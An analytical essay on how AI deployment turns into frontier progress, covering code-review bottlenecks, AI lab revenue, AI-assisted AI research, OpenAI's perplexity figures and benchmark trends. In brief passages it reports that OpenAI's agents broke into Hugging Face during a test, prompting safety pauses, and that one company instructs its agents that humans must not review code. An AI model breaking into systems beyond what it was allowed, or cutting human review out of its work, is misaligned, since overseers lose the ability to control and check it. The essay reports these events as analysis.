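Software development shows where gains get lost, because developers' tools record each stage of the work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues normally review before it goes into the product.

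Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He et al. estimated how much of this rise came from AI by comparing each developer's output before and after they first used AI with that of colleagues whose use did not change in the same months. Their main estimate is a gain of 46%. About 12% came as soon as a developer started, and the rest built up with use.

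This pattern suggests that people get more out of AI as they learn to use it, which would be a gain from deployment. But Anthropic released three stronger models during the same period, and the researchers could not separate the two causes. A made-up release they tested in August 2025 appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. The size of the gain is also uncertain. A simpler calculation gives an average increase of 42% after adoption, but two methods that compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted give 14% and 18%, and neither is statistically significant by the usual standard. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows over time.

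Review became the bottleneck. The company's total pull requests grew 3.1-fold while its reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. By the end of the study period, automated reviewers covered 84% of pull requests. The share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but the study could not measure defects that surface later.

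The added output also used a lot of computation. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, rose from $42 to $856 per developer. That is roughly $1.60 per pull request at the start and $19 at the end. Part of the increase came from developers who switched from another tool.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that the gains from AI tools shrink at each step from code to finished product. It studied a much larger group, more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when AI tools were less common. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, interactive agents and agents that work on their own.

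| Stage | Output after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

Demirer and colleagues explain this by treating AI output and human effort as complements, so that having more of one is of little use without more of the other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all. If the two inputs count equally, which is an assumption made here for simplicity, output at one stage is:

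Output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

A is the work that AI speeds up and H is human effort, and both start at 1. If H stays at 1, doubling A raises output by 21%, and even making A unlimited raises it by only 26%, because the work still needs human effort. With several such stages in a row, even a 17-fold increase in code can produce few additional releases.

Releases of new apps increased in three of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, including Apple's and Google's app stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The data also leave out software that companies build for themselves. This omission may matter because 32% of McKinsey's respondents said their organizations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they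 could build it with coding agents.

Integration with existing systems is another bottleneck. In He and colleagues' study, AI raised output by 44% in code collections started since 2022, but by only about 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. The newer collections also use more modern technology, so age may not be the only reason.

Companies disagree about how to deal with the review bottleneck. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one camp that sees human review as the obstacle and another that wants people to remain accountable at every step. The company StrongDM instructs its agents that humans must not review code. Better models could also ease the bottleneck, because code with fewer mistakes needs less checking. The lag in adoption is therefore partly a problem with the models, as was the unreliable output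 that Narayanan and Kapoor blamed in 2024.

### What revenue growth shows

Spending on AI is growing much faster than the number of firms that use it. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), an Epoch AI article, puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August. Revenue grew 3.5-fold, while the share of American firms using AI grew by about a fifth. The two figures cover different customers, but much of the revenue growth probably came from heavier use by people and companies that already paid for AI.

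You and Bye ask whether each new level of capability starts its own wave of adoption or whether demand for frontier AI as a whole will level off. A standard adoption curve shows the difference:

Growth rate = r × (1 − R / K)

R is current revenue, K is the most that customers would ever pay for AI of a given ability, and r is the initial growth rate. If K is fixed, the growth rate falls as revenue rises, reaching half of r when R is half of K. If better models raise K as fast as revenue grows, R / K stays the same and the growth rate doesn't have to fall.

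So far, a single curve with a fixed ceiling fits the companies' combined revenue badly. Growth on such a curve can only slow, but revenue grew 3.1-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and the pace in 2026 corresponds to 7.5-fold a year. A series of waves fits better. OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold after it launched ChatGPT, then slowed to threefold growth in 2024. You and Bye suggest that coding agents started another wave when they became good enough, around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

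Nobody knows how many more waves there will be. Revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 and then took about four months to double again, so growth may already be slowing, but the dates and sums are too rough to be sure. The combined revenue figure also mixes two accounting methods. When customers buy through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the whole price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share.

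Even if models stopped improving, You and Bye expect revenue to keep growing for a while as more people adopted them. AI would do more total work with the capability it already had. Revenue can raise frontier capability indirectly by paying for the chips that labs use to train the next model.

### AI systems that do AI research

A lab can also use its current model to help build the next one, which is a more direct route from deployment to frontier capability. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives some evidence that models can help. On the CORE-Bench benchmark, a model has to reproduce the results of a published paper using the paper's code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test 15 months later, though reproducing a result is easier than finding a new one.

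In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share was 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and no outsider has checked them. Despite the rise in Claude's share, the company has found no sustained twofold acceleration.

These two findings are compatible. Suppose the index measured the share of research time, which it may not, and Claude did its part instantly. The remaining 74% would take as long as before, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). Doubling the speed would require Claude to do half the work instantly. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint inside Anthropic too.

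Labs' use of AI in research is still growing quickly. In October, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month. This measures an input to research, and output can grow much more slowly. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code rose 20-fold while pull requests per developer rose only 1.7-fold.

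Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong the feedback would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computing power. Their basic model has three quantities. Algorithmic efficiency, A, rises as researchers find ways to reach a given level of performance with less training compute. Capability, C, depends on A and on training compute. The rate of new algorithmic improvements depends on human researchers, on A and on C. The total feedback is:

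E = (effect of A on new improvements) + (effect of C on new improvements) × (effect of A on C)

Each effect is the percentage change in one quantity when the other rises by 1%. Progress accelerates by itself if E is greater than 1. The first term alone is usually well below 1, because the easiest improvements come first. The second term represents the new loop, in which better algorithms produce a better model, which then helps find still better algorithms.

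Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration at a 15% gain in AI research productivity for each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score per model, which combines many benchmarks. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, a model ten points better would make research about 2.4 times as productive, while self-sustaining acceleration would require about four times.

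They call this a rough calculation, and it depends on reports that may exaggerate how much AI helps. They also find the effect has been growing, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

Feedback below the threshold can still greatly speed up progress. In the basic model, if the effects stay constant and the number of researchers grows steadily, the long-run growth rate of A is proportional to 1 / (1 − E). If the first term is 0.4 and the new loop adds 0.4, E is 0.8. That is too low for self-sustaining acceleration, but long-run growth is three times as fast as without the loop.

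Such growth may run into limits that the basic model leaves out. If AI can propose many more experiments but the lab has no additional chips to run them on, further gains in capability help less. The research agents also use chips. The gains may also be narrow. A model could become much better at making training code run faster without improving as much at the work customers pay for.

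## How to judge whether scaling trends will continue

If AI systems speed up AI research, or if shortages slow the labs down, the change should show up in published trends. The term "scaling" covers three trends. The first is growth in inputs, mainly training compute and spending. The second is the scaling law, which links those inputs to a model's error. The third is the rise in measured ability on tasks, which happens partly for reasons unrelated to error.

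Any of the three trends can change while the others continue, and each change means something different. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year but error stops falling, the scaling law has failed and labs have little reason to train larger models. If compute grows more slowly and error falls more slowly by the amount the law predicts, the law still holds and the slowdown comes from a shortage of money, power or chips. If error keeps falling but test scores stop rising, either the tests have become too easy or lower error no longer brings useful skills. If scores rise while error stays flat, the gain came from post-training, thinking time or tools.

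### OpenAI's perplexity figures

Outsiders could rarely check the error of leading models because the labs kept it secret. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a chart showing the error of the company's models from GPT-3.5 onward. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he proposes that labs agree on limits based partly on this measure and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough.

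Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token. For a text of n tokens:

Log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the actual first token, p₂ the probability it gave to the actual second token, and so on. Log-perplexity is another name for the loss in the scaling law, and perplexity is e raised to the power of that loss. A perplexity of 2 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

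OpenAI gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce major results on open mathematical problems. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.5 and then to 2.1. The test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code that it kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Code is more predictable than ordinary prose, so these values aren't comparable with Chinchilla's loss of about 1.97 on web text.

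The series covers only base models, before post-training, so it separates progress in pre-training from later gains. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the chart as showing little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Over the same period, OpenAI's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose from 126 to 153. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also have similar losses on his reading, but GPT-5.5 scores 21 points higher on the ECI. Most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to 2025 therefore seems to have come from post-training and longer reasoning. Loss began to fall quickly only with GPT-5.3, in early 2026.

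The series cannot be used to separate the effects of model size, training data and algorithms, because all three lower the loss and OpenAI publishes one number per model without its parameters, tokens or training compute. A larger share of code in the training data could also lower the loss on code without making the model much better at anything else. OpenAI attributes most of the steep fall in 2026 to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation, but does not give separate shares for research and compute.

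No one knows the floor either, which is the loss that an ideal predictor would still have on this code. The table shows how much the floor matters for the growth in effective compute needed to lower the loss from 0.91 to 0.76. The calculation uses the exponent of 0.155 from the original Chinchilla fit, which may not hold for OpenAI's code.

| Assumed floor | Reducible loss at 0.91 | Reducible loss at 0.76 | Growth in effective compute |
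|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 3× |
| 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 6× |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 19× |
| 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 71× |

The same fall in loss could mean a threefold or a 70-fold gain. If OpenAI published each model's training compute along with its loss, outsiders could begin to estimate the loss floor and check whether the scaling law still holds.

A change of tokenizer may also have distorted the chart. OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures don't correct for this. If a text has 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and 950 under the new one, the loss per token would rise from 0.91 to 0.96 even if the model predicted the whole text equally well. The flat stretch after GPT-4 would then hide some progress. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but he notes that OpenAI admits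 it has little held-out data.

Microsoft's MAI-2 base model scores 0.819 on OpenAI's test set with the same tokenizer, which Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, says is close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. For comparisons with labs that use other tokenizers, he suggests bits per byte, which divides the total error by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens.

With that comparison, one can set loss beside ability for three OpenAI models.

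| Model | Log-perplexity | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 113 (June 2023 version) |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 126 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 0.82 (inferred from Microsoft's comparison) | 161 |

Loss fell by nearly the same amount in each step, but the ECI rose by 13 points in one and 35 in the other. Pachocki gives two reasons to expect such a gap. Small reductions in loss may bring larger gains as loss approaches its floor, and reasoning at length greatly improves a model's abilities without changing its perplexity. The 21-point difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 suggests that reasoning and post-training produced most of the larger gain.

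The proposal to pace AI development by perplexity has a weakness, because a lab could stop at the agreed loss and keep improving its models through reinforcement learning and longer thinking. Pachocki suggests combining perplexity with other measurements. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, he hasn't set a first limit or a date. He expects new abilities to appear at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70, but can't say which.

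### The trend in measured ability

Epoch AI builds the ECI by fitting an S-shaped curve for each benchmark that relates a model's general ability to its expected score on that benchmark. Harder benchmarks are more informative about strong models, and a model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get an ECI score. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences and slopes are meaningful.

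Epoch AI found that the best score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, reaching about 15 points a year. A later estimate is 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year.

To look for a later break in the trend, Anthropic fits one straight line before a chosen date and another after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one, according to the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. A ratio above 1 suggests acceleration, but the result depends heavily on the date chosen. The record score rose by 11.5 points a year from o1 in December 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, then by 16.5 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, a ratio of 1.4. From GPT-5.5 Pro to GPT-6 Astra, which Epoch AI scored at 166 in September, the pace was back to about 12 points a year.

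Differences of that size are mostly noise. The 90% range for a recent top model extends about three points in each direction, so the difference between two models is uncertain by about four points if their errors are independent. Over the four months from GPT-5.5 Pro to Astra, that makes the slope uncertain by almost 12 points a year. The record could have stopped rising or risen twice as fast, and no one could tell. Even a slowdown from 14 points a year to 7 would take about seven months to exceed the uncertainty.

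The record has since reached 173, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5 mini* page, which also lists the best score to date. A line rising 14 points a year from GPT-5 would have reached about 168 by the end of November. The five-point gap could be the start of an acceleration, one lucky score, or a result of the new statistical method that Epoch AI adopted on November 4. Scores near 146 barely changed between the older table and the newer page, but that is weak evidence about scores at the top of the scale. Another few months of releases should show whether progress has accelerated.

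The newest models score higher than earlier ones but still don't do an employee's work reliably. In November, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models real tasks from its own work. None met Epoch's standard for its staff, not even the two that lead the ECI. Mowshowitz finds GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessor but worse in many practical ways, and he mostly uses the older Claude Opus 5.5.

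METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, measures how long a task a model can complete, based on the time skilled people take to do it. It fits a curve of the model's success rate against task length, and the length at which the model succeeds half the time is its 50% time horizon. METR estimates that this horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR reported only "at least 16 hours", and it warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

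The trouble is that a very strong model completes most of the longest tasks, so the point where it would fail half the time lies beyond them. If a model succeeds at a share p of tasks of length t, and β describes how steeply success falls with length, then:

Horizon = t × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

Suppose the longest tasks in a set are ten that take 16 hours each, and a model completes seven of them. With β = 1, its horizon is 37 hours. One more success would raise that to 64 hours, and one fewer would lower it to 24. With β = 0.6 and seven successes, the horizon would be 66 hours. A single task, or a small change in an assumption, can therefore shift the result as much as several months of progress would. Longer tasks would solve the problem, but METR would have to pay skilled people to spend days or weeks on each one.

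ECI scores can't reliably predict time horizons, because the relationship between the two has changed. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, but between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 it corresponded to about 1.75 doublings. Extrapolating from Opus 4.6 to a score of 173 at the earlier rate gives a horizon of roughly 150 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work. The later rate gives roughly 950 hours, or about half a year.

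### Two models and two harnesses

None of these trends shows how much of a gain came from the model and how much from the way people run it. A simple experiment would separate the two by running an old and a new model, each with an old and a new harness, on the same tasks with the same budget per task. The numbers below are invented.

| Tasks solved out of 100, at $5 per task | Old harness | New harness |
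|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30 | 42 |
| New model | 45 | 70 |

The whole gain is 40 tasks. With the old harness, the new model adds 15. With the old model, the new harness adds 12. That leaves 13 tasks that neither change explains alone:

Interaction = 70 − 45 − 42 + 30 = 13

The interaction is the extra gain from having both upgrades. It might arise because only the new model can use the new harness's tools. Someone who upgrades the model first will credit it with 15 tasks and the harness with 25, while someone who upgrades the harness first will credit it with 12 and the model with 28. Both sides of the debate could cite this experiment and be right about their own order of upgrades. Averaging the two orders gives 21.5 tasks to the model and 18.5 to the harness, but that split is a convention for dividing credit and doesn't show how much each upgrade caused.

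A negative interaction would mean that the two changes partly replace each other, as when a new model no longer needs a workaround. Scores near 100% also produce negative interactions, because the better model has little room to improve. The tasks should therefore be hard enough to leave room for improvement in all four cells.

The test needs more tasks than most benchmarks have. With 100 separate tasks per cell, the 95% range for the interaction is about 19 tasks in each direction, so if the measured interaction is 13 tasks, the true one could easily be zero. Giving every combination the same tasks narrows the range, and so does repeating the runs.

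Equal cost is also hard to define. A $200 monthly subscription to Claude Ultra buys up to $11,726 of Claude Opus 5.5 at the prices developers pay, but only $2,460 of Claude Fable 5.2, according to SemiAnalysis figures that Mowshowitz quotes. Two setups that cost a developer the same could therefore use up amounts of a subscriber's allowance that differ almost fivefold. Chip time is the best measure for deciding what a lab should do with limited hardware, but companies don't publish it.

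Published data rarely fill all four cells, because companies change the model and the harness together. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it also updated the harness of its agent Codex and reported that the two together completed browser tasks 1.9 times as fast as the existing GPT-5.6 Sol setup. In a separate simulation of computer use, Astra took 40 minutes per task and Sol took 75, also about 1.9 times as fast. Because the two tests used different tasks, comparing their results can't show how much the new harness contributed.

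The results on ARC-AGI-3 come closest. Keeping a model's reasoning between moves added 36 points for Astra at its highest effort and 25 for Sol, which suggests an interaction of 11 points. But Astra played unpublished games and Sol public ones, at different costs, and Astra was close to the maximum score. MindStudio, which sells tools for building AI agents, says Sol improved from 7.8% to about 38%, but it mistakenly combines results from the unpublished and public games. Using its figures reduces the apparent interaction to about 6 points.

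Even a perfect version of this test can't show whether a new model improved because of its size or better training. For that, researchers again need models of different sizes from the same generation, such as the three Llama 3.1 models, which Meta trained on similar amounts of data. Epoch AI scores them at 115 for 8 billion parameters, 125 for 70 billion and 129 for 405 billion. That is about 8 points for each tenfold increase in size, and so in training compute. If the same rate held at the frontier, fivefold annual growth in training compute would add between 5 and 6 points a year, while the record has been rising by 14. However, the range for the smallest model's score is 104 to 121, so the true rate could be anywhere from just over half to almost twice as high. Llama 3.1 also predates most work on reasoning models, which may benefit more from size.

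### What can pass for a slowdown or a breakthrough

Undisclosed compute is the most common obstacle to judging these trends. Vellum, another company that sells AI tools, says Astra was OpenAI's largest training run and used more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas. Running for 90 days at 40% utilization, 100,000 H100s would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the same number of GB200 chips working at 8 bits could perform five times as much. Even if Vellum is right, nobody can tell whether Astra was above or below the trend in training compute without knowing the type of chip and the length of the run.

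Tests that have become too easy make progress look slower than it is. Epoch AI records top scores of 99% on ARC-AGI-1 and 100% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, so neither test can measure further improvement. Yet Mowshowitz reports that a mathematician working with Claude has proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and that Anthropic has since cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Developers can also make progress look faster than it is by tuning models to benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively.

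A gain from a changed harness can be mistaken for a better model, as happened in news stories about Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score. Safeguards can instead make tests understate what the underlying model can do. For example, Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* reports that OpenAI built the public version of Astra to refuse advanced cybersecurity tasks.

Safety pauses are a newer source of confusion. OpenAI slowed frontier model development in August 2026, after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28. In September, after further incidents, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models, and Reuters reported that it had shelved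 the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

None of this is evidence that scaling fails. OpenAI stopped because it could not control its models well enough, partly because they had become so capable. But on a chart of released models, a two-month delay looks like a loss of 2.3 ECI points, and the next release may look like a sudden jump. Anyone fitting a trend should mark the pauses and, where possible, use the date when each model finished training. The loss of new base models gives a partial check. If it keeps falling while ability stalls, the cause is more likely to be a pause or a problem in post-training than a failure of the scaling law.

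### Readings to expect in 2027 and 2028

A forecast is more useful when its author says in advance what evidence would count against it. Supporters of the three views have not published such criteria, so those below are inferences from their arguments, and the exact thresholds are a matter of judgment.

| Indicator | Latest reading | Better deployment | Larger models | Serving hardware decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
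| Log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models | About 0.76 or lower | Above 0.70 in both years | 0.68 to 0.70 in 2027, lower in 2028 | Small fall in 2027, larger in 2028 as bigger racks arrive |
| Model's share of the gain in a two-by-two test | Unknown | Under half in both years | Over half in both years | Over half only once new racks can serve larger models |
| Growth of the largest training runs | About fivefold a year since 2020 | Under twofold a year by 2028 | At least threefold a year in both years | Follows purchases of new racks |
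| Largest open model in wide use | 2.8 trillion parameters | Under 3 trillion in both years | Over 5 trillion in 2027, over 10 trillion in 2028 | Up to 10 trillion in 2027, more only with the racks due in 2028 |
| ECI gap between a lab's largest and smaller models | Unknown, as labs rarely disclose sizes | Narrows each year | Holds or widens | Widens when new racks arrive |
| Best ECI score | Rising about 14 points a year | About 14 a year | 14 or more a year | About 14 a year |

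People quote the last row most, but it is nearly useless for settling this dispute, because all three views are compatible with a steady rise in the best score and differ on what causes it. The two-by-two test would be the most informative, and independent testers could run it if labs kept old models available. Loss is the next best measure, provided that OpenAI keeps publishing it and other labs start to.

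A single row of the table can mislead when read alone. For example, if the largest training runs grow less than twofold a year while loss still falls as the scaling law predicts, the slowdown reflects a shortage rather than a flaw in the case for larger models. Readings from 2028 should count for more than those from 2027 because the largest sites and racks now planned will not be in use until 2028.

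### How earlier predictions have done

In November 2024, press reports described shrinking gains from larger pre-training runs, and many readers concluded that scaling was over. Whether this was right depends on which of the three trends is considered. The reports were wrong about inputs, since spending and training compute kept growing. They were partly right about error, because OpenAI's loss improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from GPT-4.5, but this plateau ended when pre-training improved quickly in 2026. "Scaling is over" was a very poor forecast of ability, as the best ECI score rose by 30 points between December 2024 and late 2026.

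The release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 renewed the pessimism about scaling. The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4.5 Feels Like a Letdown But It’s OpenAI’s Biggest Bet Yet* called the model a step back before a big jump that would come within weeks or months. Seven weeks later, OpenAI released o3, which scored nine points higher than GPT-4.5 on the ECI. The newsletter was right about the jump, but nobody has confirmed that GPT-4.5 contributed to o3's gains.

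Ilya Sutskever's forecast that an age of research would begin in 2026 is harder to judge. According to *From Code Red to Code Red*, he also said that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform what AI can do. OpenAI attributes the fall in loss in 2026 to research and compute together, which fits his view of research but doesn't support the idea that compute has stopped mattering. At fivefold growth a year, a hundredfold increase takes almost three years, so his claim about scale can't be tested before late 2028.

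Pachocki has done better so far. According to The Decoder, he called recent progress "surprisingly slow" in April 2026 and promised large gains, and OpenAI's loss has since fallen steeply. He could see results from unreleased models, so his success is weaker evidence of foresight, but it is a good reason to take labs' private data seriously. Traders on the forecasting site Manifold also seem to have forecast well. In *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, they thought a score between 170 and 175 was most likely, at 29%. However, the odds are undated, and a forecast made in November would deserve little credit.

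Dettmers wrote in December 2025 that scaling had one or two years left. The first year has just ended, with no sign that OpenAI's loss or the ECI has stopped improving. The second ends in December 2027. For him to be right, loss would have to level off during 2027 even as labs train with more compute, or compute growth would have to stall because new chips are hardly better than old ones. A year of flat ECI scores caused by safety pauses would not support his prediction.
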